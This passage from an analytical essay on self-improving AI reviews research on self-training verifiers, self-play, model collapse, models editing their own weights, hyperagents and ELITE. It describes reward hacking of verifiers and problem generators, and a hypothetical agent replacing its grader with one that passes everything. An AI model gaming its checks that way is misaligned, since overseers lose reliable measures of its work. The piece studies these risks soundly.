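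The results of later rounds depend on whether the verifier's mistakes are random or consistent. If they are random, every wrong answer has a one-in-five chance of being accepted each time. A model that learned to match the accepted answers would be right 68% of the time, and further rounds would raise this to 91% and then 98%. But a verifier may accept the same wrong answers every time, perhaps because it fails to detect a missing case in a proof. Training then makes those wrong answers more common along with the right ones. In later rounds the verifier accepts every answer, so accuracy stays at 68%. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without the model planning to exploit the verifier.

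The 94% figure also assumes that the model has a 30% chance of solving each problem. If it always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, seven extra tries add nothing. The lenient verifier is then harmful, because every answer it accepts on the problems the model can't solve is wrong. Real models fall between these two cases, so self-training works best on problems that the model solves some of the time. A fixed set of problems will run out of these as the model improves.

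### Models that set their own problems

Games avoid this shortage. According to *SPADE*, AlphaGo combined neural networks, search and self-play to defeat a human champion at Go, and its successor AlphaZero then learned chess, shogi and Go without any human data. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so the problems get harder as it improves. The rules also determine who won, so the program can check each result automatically and without error.

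To get something similar for language models, researchers have one copy of a model set problems for another. In Absolute Zero, the problems are about short programs. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) explains that the system runs code to check whether a solution is correct and whether a task is at a useful level of difficulty. Running code therefore provides the feedback that the rules provide in chess.

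R-Zero relies less on outside checks. It separately trains two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes mathematical questions and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger earns a reward when the Solver is uncertain, measured by how much the Solver's repeated answers to the same question disagree. If the Solver always gives the same answer, the question was probably too easy. The Challenger loses some of its reward for writing repetitive questions.

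A related system, Agent0, adds tools and trains its solver on whichever answer gets the most votes. Voting can pick the right answer even when the model is usually wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right answer wins. But if it gives one wrong answer 35% of the time, that answer wins and training reinforces it. Voting is therefore a verifier that makes systematic mistakes, which is the bad case in the example above.

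The results so far are mixed. R-Zero improves for a few iterations and then levels off, according to *SPADE*. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites work attributing such plateaus to reward hacking by the problem generator. This could happen because a muddled question produces as much disagreement as a hard one. Chen and colleagues describe a systematic study of self-play which concluded that avoiding collapse depends on controlling what enters the training set and tying the reward to reality. When either failed, self-play collapsed by default. They also report that language models in long conversations with themselves drift into the same few states whatever the topic, a serious problem for a process that needs a constant supply of new questions.

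One remedy is to bring in outside material. SPICE, for example, draws its questions and reference answers from documents, while R-Few uses labelled examples. These may be sensible choices, but they give up on the idea of improving without human data. Another is to find better checks. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), a model invents optimisation problems and learns to formulate them for solver software, with no human-annotated examples. This only works where such software exists. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play research stays within mathematics and code for this reason. (Who supplies the checks is a question about guidance, which the next section takes up.)

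### Can a closed system gain information?

A more fundamental objection, close to Mahoney's argument about self-improving programs, is that training a model on its own outputs would seem to give it no new information. Those outputs depend only on the model's weights, its prompts and some random numbers.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a careful version of this objection. Let $Q$ be the distribution of a model's outputs, and let $R$ be a successor trained to predict them. Training penalises the successor more heavily the lower the probability it gave to each output. Its average penalty, $L(R)$, splits into two parts:

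$$L(R) = H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,R)$$

The first term is the entropy of $Q$, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far $R$ differs from $Q$, and it reaches its minimum of zero when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy, so a model can't improve by only imitating itself.

In practice it will probably get worse, because it learns from a limited number of samples. Define diversity $V$ as the probability that two outputs drawn at random are different. If each generation learns only from $N$ samples of the one before, then on average

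$$V_{\text{next}} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)V$$

With 100 samples per generation, diversity falls by about 63% over 100 generations. Rare outputs are the most likely to disappear, and the loop cannot restore them once they do. Researchers call this degradation model collapse. The formula describes simple resampling, and Zenil and colleagues say that training a neural network is more complicated. But they report that studies of generative models have found the same loss of rare events when synthetic data replaces the original data. Keeping the original data and adding to it can prevent this loss.

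A model may need only a little outside data to avoid collapse. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes some of the true distribution into each round. If the true share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the initial error eventually disappears, even though the share shrinks towards zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains. The error disappears only if the sum of the shares grows without limit, so training almost entirely on synthetic data is not by itself a reason to expect collapse.

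The objection also has a theorem behind it, the data-processing inequality. Suppose a learner has observations $D$ and background knowledge $B$ about some unknown mechanism $M$, and computes an output $Y$ from them. Then

$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;D,B)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. No amount of clever processing can raise the left side above the right.

One can accept the theorem and still reply that learners are usually nowhere near the limit. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a list in which one position is marked. If the list has 1,024 positions, knowing which one is marked provides 10 bits. A learner with time to inspect only half the list gains 5.5 bits on average, while one that can inspect all of it gains 10. The list contains the same information in both cases, but more computation makes more of it usable. Similarly, a large number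 determines its prime factors, though finding them may take years.

I think this reply succeeds for mathematics, programming and games, where most facts follow from rules the model already has. A proof checker adds no information about the world, but it can identify which of the model's guesses were right. The objection still holds for facts that don't follow from information the model already has. Self-play can't reveal who won an election held after training ended, or whether a new drug works. An agent could find out by running experiments or reading the news, but then it wouldn't be a closed system. Zenil and colleagues also distinguish between a system that needs no people and one that is cut off from the world.

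They also ran a small experiment with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of bits. A program saw the first eight bits and had to predict the rest. One version treated its own predictions as further evidence. After 14 rounds its accuracy was 54%, about where it started, although its theory agreed perfectly with everything it had accepted. Two other versions received a true bit in each round and reached 99% and 100%. This demonstrates that a program's agreement with itself is not evidence that it is right. But the "verifier" here supplied new data, so the experiment doesn't show how far a loop could improve by checking alone.

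### New abilities or sharper ones?

Even where a verifier works well, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only "sharpens" it, so that it reliably does what it could already do occasionally.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning do better than the original models on a single try, but the original models catch up when both get a large number of tries. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on five models and three sets of mathematics problems. On average, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 tries by 0.5 percentage points.

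They trace the problem to how the training works. The model makes a group of tries at each problem, and each try gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the training signal for a try is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. If two tries out of eight are right, they get a signal of about +1.7 each and the others get −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every signal is zero. The model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

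Cai and colleagues then got past this limit with outside help. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability, trained it briefly on a teacher's worked solutions, and went back to reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved within 256 tries rose to 9.8 percentage points above that of the original models.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at which words reinforcement learning changes in a model's answers. The training had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens (words or parts of words). This affected about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model start with "Alright" recovered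 35% of it. The combined model also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, against 61.4% for the trained model.

The training may have taught the model a lot even though it changed few of the model's token choices. When the researchers substituted the original model's top-ranked token at the points of disagreement, accuracy was only 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the trained model's choices. Similarly, a club chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would win many more games, and the small share of moves would not show how much more the grandmaster knew about chess.

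Other experiments suggest that models can learn to combine skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had seen in training, and could find solutions with new structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by chaining simpler ones together. On chains of three, a model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained without chains, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that the model must already have the basic skills. Without them, reinforcement learning only amplifies what the model can already do.

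The two views can describe the same improvement. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million tries. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will solve the problem 82% of the time. This is sharpening if we look at single steps, but a new ability if we look at whole problems. AlphaZero is an extreme case. A player that chose legal moves at random would eventually play every brilliant move, given an enormous number of games, so in the strictest sense AlphaZero only sharpened what random play could already do.

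The 256-try test also somewhat overstates the ability of the original models. Many of the problems come from AIME, a competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of tries will get some right by luck.

The evidence for sharpening shows that self-training is likely to stall unless the model sometimes succeeds, so that training has a success to reinforce, and has a series of problems that gradually get harder. It doesn't show that self-training must stall. Self-play provides such a series in games, but the plateaus of systems like R-Zero suggest that nobody has yet reproduced this reliably for language models without outside material.

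### Changing weights without training

In all of these methods, a fixed training algorithm decides how the weights change. A system called SEAL gives the model slightly more control, letting it write its own training data and choose some of the settings for the update after reinforcement learning has trained it to do so effectively. But Fan, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that SEAL still changes the weights by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They tested a method without gradient descent, in which a model examines its own weights, works out what to change and writes the new values in code.

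The model was Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. At the start of a session, it received its graded answers to 256 practice mathematics problems. It could then write Python code to read and replace its weights. It could also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or inspect its hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. The software blocked gradients and all training. Each test compared the edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random seeds.

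If the model selected an edit to keep, the software tested the edit once on 256 reserved problems, and the model then submitted or withdrew it. Fan and colleagues evaluated each submitted edit on 490 problems that were not used in any session, with eight answers per problem. On the same problems, 57.2% of the unedited model's answers were correct.

They ran eight sessions. In three, the model rejected every edit it tried. In two more, it withdrew its edit after the check found almost no benefit. It submitted the other three:

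| Session | Edit | Change on reserved problems (points) | Change on the 490 unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one parameter by 3.0 in 7 layers | +2.5 ± 1.2 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| 2 | Subtracted a multiple of one measured direction in the last layer | +6.6 ± 1.5 | +4.0 |
| 8 | Raised the same parameter as session 1 by 0.5 in 48 layers | +2.5 ± 1.2 | +6.6 |

The best edit is a simple change to a parameter that affects how quickly certain layers forget earlier text. The model's explanation was that faster forgetting would keep long reasoning from getting stuck.

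The edit from session 8 appears to have improved the model's score almost entirely by helping it finish more answers within the limit of 16,384 tokens. Answers that hit the limit counted as wrong, and the edit reduced their share from 33.6% to 26.1%. Among the answers that did finish, about 86% were right both before and after the edit, so there is no sign that the model became better at mathematics. In one case the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. Only 5.6% of its answers were loops, however, so a higher limit might have let it finish many of the other unfinished answers without any edit.

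Fan and colleagues say that over the eight sessions the model in use "only gets better", which is true but could mislead. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so session 8 did not build on session 2. If those two sessions had happened in the opposite order, accuracy would have gone down. The check on reserved problems was also too noisy to rank the three edits. It gave the best and the worst the same score, and a loop that relied on it to choose between edits would often choose badly.

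The smaller models in the same family did much worse. The 2B model described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" and never made an edit. The 4B model guessed at edits, such as adding random noise to its weights. The edited version solved no problems in any of its 17 tests, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't detect any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. The 27B model compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, edited its weights along the difference, and dropped the edits that did poorly in its tests.

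This looks like the threshold in the STOP experiments, where GPT-4 could improve an improver and GPT-3.5 made it worse. But each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, and even the 27B model failed in most of its sessions, so we can't say where the threshold is or how sharp it is.

In a second task, the researchers used noise to overwrite eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They told the undamaged model only that some values in the copy were corrupt. It found the matrix, whose largest weight was 1,397 times the typical one, and capped the extreme values. The copy's accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The model had also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, and repairing only the damaged one would have given 55.0%. On image problems, which the model had not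 used to find the repair, the copy's accuracy rose from 7% to 70%, compared with 84% for the undamaged model. In some ways this result is more impressive than the 6.6 points, because the model had to locate a hidden fault. It is also easier to interpret, because the researchers knew that the fault existed and could be fixed.

The experiment used no new human data beyond practice problems with answer keys, and the model chose every edit itself. This counts as lasting self-improvement, but it isn't recursive, because the edited model never ran a session of its own. Fan and colleagues leave that step for future work.

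## How much of the guidance still comes from people?

Even the experiment in which a language model chose every edit to its own weights involved a lot of human help. Fan and colleagues supplied the model, the practice problems, the answer keys and the tools. Their software opened each session with a report on how the model was failing, and they asked the model for an edit that would reduce those failures without lowering accuracy. The tools included a ready-made function for weakening one direction in a weight matrix, and in a separate set of sessions, the model submitted an edit that did this. The model's best edit owed less to the researchers, since it was a kind of change that the function doesn't make.

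The same audit works for any self-improving system, and the table below applies it to five. Two of them need an introduction. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the part of itself that proposes changes. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, which improves coding agents without scoring them on any tasks. In the table, "people" includes the companies that trained the base models.

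| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE² | ELITE | Self-rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | People | People | People | People | People, then the model edits it |
| Starting agent | People | People (very simple) | People (simplified older agent) | People | People (tools and session software) |
| Tasks | People: coding | People: four fields | People: AI research | None during the run | People: mathematics problems |
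| Score | People: test suites | People: tests, human verdicts, a simulator | People: hidden grades | None, but people wrote pass-or-fail checks | People: answer keys |
| Selection rule | People | People | People | Model picks changes to merge; people's check accepts or rejects the result | Model, after an automatic check |
| Improver | Agent, with a fixed step that tells it what to improve | Agent, from a one-line instruction | People: Weco's production agent | Agent, following people's procedure and prompts | Model |
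| Budget | People: 80 rounds | People: up to 200 rounds | People: 100 agents, dollar limit per task | People: 10 generations | People: 20 model runs, 200 code runs |

All five systems meet the mildest grade, the unattended run. Zhang and colleagues monitored their experiments, but the loop never pauses for approval. None meets the strongest grade, the undesigned goal. People chose both the tasks and the scores in four of the systems. ELITE uses neither, but its prompts still set the goal of a better coding agent.

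The systems differ mainly on the middle grade, which requires a method that people didn't design. Hyperagents come closest to meeting it. AIDE² fails it most clearly, because a human-engineered agent proposed every change. People also designed ELITE's procedure for proposing, building and merging changes. The self-rewriting model had more freedom within each session, but it never changed how it made edits.

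### An improver that can rewrite itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what the agent should change about itself is fixed. People wrote its prompt with coding benchmarks in mind, where skill at the task should also help the agent edit its own code. Zhang and colleagues point out that skill at writing poetry might not help with self-editing.

A hyperagent is a single program with two editable parts. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent starts with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can also look up earlier results and see how many rounds remain.

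The archive and the rule for choosing parents closely follow the Darwin Gödel Machine's. If agent $i$ has a score of $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average score of the three best agents. An agent that scores 0.1 below this average and has no children gets a weight of 0.27. One that scores 0.1 above it but already has three children gets only 0.18. The rule therefore keeps giving weaker agents a chance. In the main experiments, the hyperagent can't change this rule.

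On the Polyglot coding benchmark, hyperagents solved 26.7% of the full set after 80 rounds, slightly less than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%. Hyperagents were also tested outside coding. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In robot reward design, it had to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk forward during the run, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median final test score over five runs of 100 rounds each.

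| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, improver frozen at the start | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with a prompt that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The second and third rows are ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the system to see whether it mattered. The system made much less progress when the original improver made all the changes, and also when each new version replaced the previous one.

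The last two rows give a rough idea of what human guidance can be worth. Adapting one prompt took the Darwin Gödel Machine from 0.0 to 0.590 in paper review. Hyperagents did at least as well without anyone adapting anything. (Their lead over the adapted version is not statistically significant.)

The starting scores of zero make the progress look larger than it was, however. The starting agent scored zero on paper reviews because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so the software marked them all wrong. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Much of the rise to 0.710 therefore came from learning the format, although the final score also beat the 0.630 of a reviewing agent that people had built.

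### Did the improver get better at improving?

In *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey centred on robotics, Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026) set a strict test for recursion, which requires the changed improver to make a better next improvement than a frozen one would have. They find that few of the systems they review make a recursive update at all. Srikanth and colleagues tried a similar test on AIDE², letting an evolved agent run the outer loop for 50 steps. The final grade averaged 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-engineered agent ran it. With three runs each, this doesn't show that either agent is better.

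Zhang and colleagues got a much clearer result using a measure called improvement@50. An improver gets 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and the measure is how far the test score rises:

$$\text{imp@50} = S(A_{\text{best}}) - S(A_{\text{start}})$$

Here $S$ is the score on test problems, $A_{\text{start}}$ is the initial task agent, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the new task agent that did best on a separate set of validation problems. The improver doesn't change during the 50 rounds, so the measure reflects how good it already is at improving other agents.

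The task, which none of the improvers had worked on before, was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct. The researchers picked an agent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robot design, choosing ones whose descendants had improved on them substantially within a few steps. They then carried over either the whole agent, only its improver or only its task-solving part.

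| Carried over from the earlier runs | improvement@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.000 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

Nearly all of the benefit came with the improver. This is the best evidence from the five systems for the argument's second premise, that some changes an agent makes to itself raise its ability to make further ones. It is better evidence than rising scores alone because it separates skill at improving from skill at the task.

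The improvers had mostly learned good habits. They had written code to record every version's score and save conclusions for later. In one note, the agent wrote that version 55 was its most accurate paper reviewer but too harsh, that version 64 was better balanced, and that a later change had over-corrected. In another case, the system was accepting 99% of papers, and its decisions were right 49% of the time. The improver added a check for lopsided answers, and accuracy rose to 63%.

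The result is less impressive as a measure of mathematical judgement. The initial task agent again scored zero because of its output format, and choosing among the four grades at random would score about 0.25. ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt written by people, scored 0.670, so the carried-over improvers ended up close to one good human prompt. Paper review is also a judging task and had the same formatting problem, so the carried-over improvers may have brought a fix for it as well as a general skill at improving. Still, the initial improver had 50 rounds to fix the format and mostly failed.

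The head start also seems to fade. When the improver could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents that started with a carried-over agent reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from scratch. The difference is not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that improvements compound from one run to the next.

Throughout these tests, people still controlled the base model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds. They also controlled the choice of parents, except in a side experiment where hyperagents started with random selection and could rewrite the selection rule. The average score over paper review and robot design was 0.428 when selection stayed random, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the researchers' rule. These differences aren't significant either, but there is no sign that the agents could design a better rule than the researchers.

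### Improvement without task scores

Hyperagents still depend on scores that people supply. ELITE tests whether an agent can do without them. In each generation:

1. The base model reads the agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes seven improvements.
2. The system builds seven variants of the same parent agent, each with one of the improvements.
3. Software discards the variants that fail basic checks.
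4. The coding agent compares the remaining variants and writes a single new agent that combines the most useful compatible changes.
5. If the new agent passes a stricter set of checks, it replaces the parent.

The system never tests these agents on a benchmark. Ren and colleagues did that only afterwards, when they compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates agents by their descendants. The table gives averages over three runs with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

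| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Tasks run for scoring | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – | – |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE almost matched its rivals on SWE-bench Pro, even though they had evolved on the same 60 tasks used for the test. On the other two benchmarks, which none of the methods had used, the rivals scored about the same as when they started, and ELITE scored higher. It led by only two to four tasks out of 50, but it also led on both benchmarks with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. With that model, it was further behind its rivals on SWE-bench Pro. The savings in time and money are harder to interpret because the methods had different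 budgets and did different amounts of work in parallel.

Task scores still help with whatever they measure. In one variant, the researchers dropped the merging step and instead kept whichever of the seven agents did best on 30 Pro tasks. That version reached 91.7% on Pro in a single run but did worse than the full system on the other two benchmarks.

The remaining checks were essential. The first set tests whether the changed code compiles and loads, and whether the agent edited only the files it was allowed to edit. The second also runs the new agent through a few short scenarios to see whether it calls its tools correctly and stops when it should. Without these checks, ELITE averaged 52.0% over the three benchmarks, below the starting agent's 62.7%. But code that runs may still be worse than the code it replaced. In one run, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on Pro, and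 the system had no way to detect this.

ELITE still needs an evaluator to decide which changes are worth keeping. The base model now does this by reading the code and applying what it has learned about programming. For example, it could recognize without a benchmark that a tool should report when a command fails, but to do so it needed to have learned from code that people wrote.

### Who judges the judge?

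If an agent also supplied the goal by writing its own tests, some of those tests might be bad, so something would have to check them, and then something would have to check the checker. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar regress for improvers, where a second improver could work on the first but would then need an improver of its own. Their solution is to let the improver edit itself.

This solution doesn't work as well for judges. An improver that edits itself badly will tend to produce agents with lower scores, which the selection rule will favour less, but a judge that edits itself badly may raise the scores. Suppose a grader passes 60% of an agent's answers, and the agent replaces it with one that passes everything. The score rises to 100%, so the change counts as an improvement even though the answers are the same.

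The agent could require the old grader to approve the new one. But the old grader can only compare the new grader's verdicts with its own. If it insists on agreement, the standards will never improve. If it tolerates disagreement, it needs some reason to think that the new grader is right in the cases where they differ, and that reason has to come from somewhere else. (According to Ren and colleagues, a system called the Red Queen Gödel Machine does evolve its evaluation criteria along with its agents, but it still relies on evidence from tasks.)

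Evolving the programs would not necessarily avoid the regress. Programs could compete for computing time, with the winners copying themselves, and nobody would have to grade survival. But someone would have to build the environment in which they compete, which is a lot like choosing a score. If programs earned computing time by solving puzzles, the puzzles would be the test. The programs could instead compete in an environment that nobody designed for the purpose, such as the real economy. The criterion would then be undesigned, but there would be less reason to expect general intelligence to emerge, since bacteria have survived for billions of years without becoming intelligent.

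Prediction is a more promising way to do without human guidance. An agent can predict how an experiment will turn out, run it and compare the prediction with the result. The standard for a correct prediction stays the same when the agent rewrites itself, so no further judge is needed. The agent can also make as many predictions as it likes, and predicting well across many subjects would require much of what people mean by general intelligence.

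An agent that is rewarded for accurate predictions and also chooses what to predict could get a perfect record by predicting that a blank wall will stay blank. Rewarding it for finding surprises would discourage this, but then it might watch static on a screen, which never stops being surprising. It might be better to reward the agent for improving its predictions, since it can't get better at predicting either the wall or the static. A person would still have designed this goal, but it would be a single rule rather than hundreds of benchmark tasks, so it would leave far more of the direction to the agent.

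A proof checker can be a short program that people inspect once and then leave alone. If the checker is correct and its axioms are sound, it will never accept a false theorem, but it can't assess whether a theorem was worth proving. An agent rewarded for each new theorem could prove that 1 + 1 = 2, that 1 + 2 = 3, and so on forever. A Gödel machine does prove that its changes are useful, but only relative to a utility function that its designers wrote.

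So the regress can stop without a person at the top, but a stopping point that also leads towards general intelligence is harder to find unless a person has chosen the environment, the rule for picking predictions or the kind of theorem that counts.

### Does inherited knowledge count as guidance?

An agent may not need people to choose its goals if it can already judge what is worth doing. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about which theorems matter, which experiments are informative and what makes code good. A model asked to set its own goals would therefore probably choose fairly sensible ones, but its choices would still depend on judgements that people had already written down.

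The experiments show this inheritance. When hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents, they came up with versions of the upper confidence bound in every run. AIDE²'s final agent uses the same formula to divide its effort. Nobody told the agents to use it, but researchers had published it in 2002.

Whether this counts as human-designed guidance depends on the grade. It doesn't affect whether a run is unattended, but it does count against calling the method undesigned, because a person designed the upper confidence bound, even if not for this purpose. When judging whether the goal is undesigned, it seems more reasonable to treat what the model has read as education. A scientist whose teachers shaped her sense of what is interesting can still choose her own research. Most of the training text, unlike ELITE's prompts, wasn't written to steer a self-improving agent.

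The comparison with education has limits. After training a model on text, companies usually train it further to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers they want. This training is deliberate and probably affects which goals the model would choose, so it is closer to guidance than the text is. An agent that picked its own goals after such training would be a borderline case for the strongest grade.

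The rest of the guidance still matters, even if it is called education. Judgement learned from human writing should be most reliable where people already know what good work looks like. In one of ELITE's runs, the first accepted update raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, while the next four added only five points between them. Some of this slowdown may be due to the test, since only 11 unsolved tasks remained. But Ren and colleagues expect that once the obvious faults are gone, the remaining ones will depend more on how the agent behaves on real tasks, which it can't learn just by reading its own code. Inherited judgement may therefore be enough for an agent that applies what people already know, but much less dependable for one trying to go beyond it.

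## How far could agents get by following methods people already know?

Agents could reach general intelligence by following known methods only if three conditions hold. The methods must be sufficient, agents must be able to carry them out from start to finish, and the agents must have the computing power, data and permissions the work requires.

The first requirement, that today's methods can lead to AGI, doesn't depend on agents. If those methods can't produce AGI, agents using them will fail just as people would, though perhaps sooner. If they can, people could also use them to get there, and agents would matter only because they were faster or needed no help. We could therefore have an agent that is excellent at AI research and still not know whether the methods are good enough.

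### The methods

Companies build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, use tools and reason through problems.

Training a bigger network on more text with more computing power is the most expensive way to get a better model, but it takes the least ingenuity. Developers can also improve the data by filtering out junk, changing the proportions of different kinds of text and adding examples of skills the model lacks. They can use reinforcement learning on more tasks with checkable answers, and they can tune the harness.

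Another method, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This helps developers who are behind catch up, but the developer with the best model has no stronger one to copy. That model can still learn from its own best answers, as in self-training.

All of these involve a lot of skilled but fairly routine work, such as finding data, writing training code, choosing settings and working out why a run crashed. On this route, agents would have to do all of it.

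### Short experiments on small models

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, gave a coding agent 630 lines of code for training a small language model and left it to run experiments for two days (Kahn, 2026, *'The Karpathy Loop'*). The system, autoresearch, ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, it trained 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% performance gain on a company model after 37 experiments overnight.

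Only one experiment in 35 found an improvement, so the agent's advantage was partly persistence. Some critics said autoresearch mostly repeated AutoML, an older set of methods for automatically tuning models. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments or look things up on the internet. Progress through known methods doesn't require originality, so it doesn't matter much here who is right.

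Karpathy supplied the goal, the metric and a file of instructions on what the agent mustn't change and when it should stop. The agent also worked on a separate, much smaller model rather than improving itself. Karpathy thinks doing the same for the largest models is "just engineering". Swarms of agents would tune small models and try the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones, with people contributing "optionally". This assumes that what helps a small model also helps a large one. The 11% result supports that assumption only mildly, because both of Karpathy's models were small.

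Benchmarks test agents on a wider range of machine-learning work. MLE-bench uses 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which agents with an elaborate harness won medals in up to 47% of these contests. The contest organisers supply the data and define the problem. PostTrainBench leaves more to the agent, which has to carry out post-training itself.

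The agent receives a small pretrained model, a target test, one high-end graphics chip and ten hours. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested strategy, but it can search the web. Rank and colleagues paired four models with seven tests to make 28 tasks. The table shows average scores (in per cent) for the base models, the models that Claude Opus 4.6 trained, and the developers' official post-trained versions.

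| Test | Base, no examples in the prompt | Base, a few examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
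| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Opus 4.6 had the highest average of any agent, and it roughly tripled the base models' score. But the base models often failed only because they answered in the wrong format. On the science test, they scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training.

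Opus 4.6's five-point lead over that figure comes entirely from function calling, where a model must write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. On the other six tests combined, the models Opus 4.6 trained did slightly worse than untrained models given examples in the prompt.

On function calling, some agents trained models that outscored the companies' own versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's version scored 67%. But Google was making a general assistant, and the agent was training for a single test. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a model more specialised and less general. Specialising a model with few resources is useful, but to reach AGI, an agent would need to make models more general.

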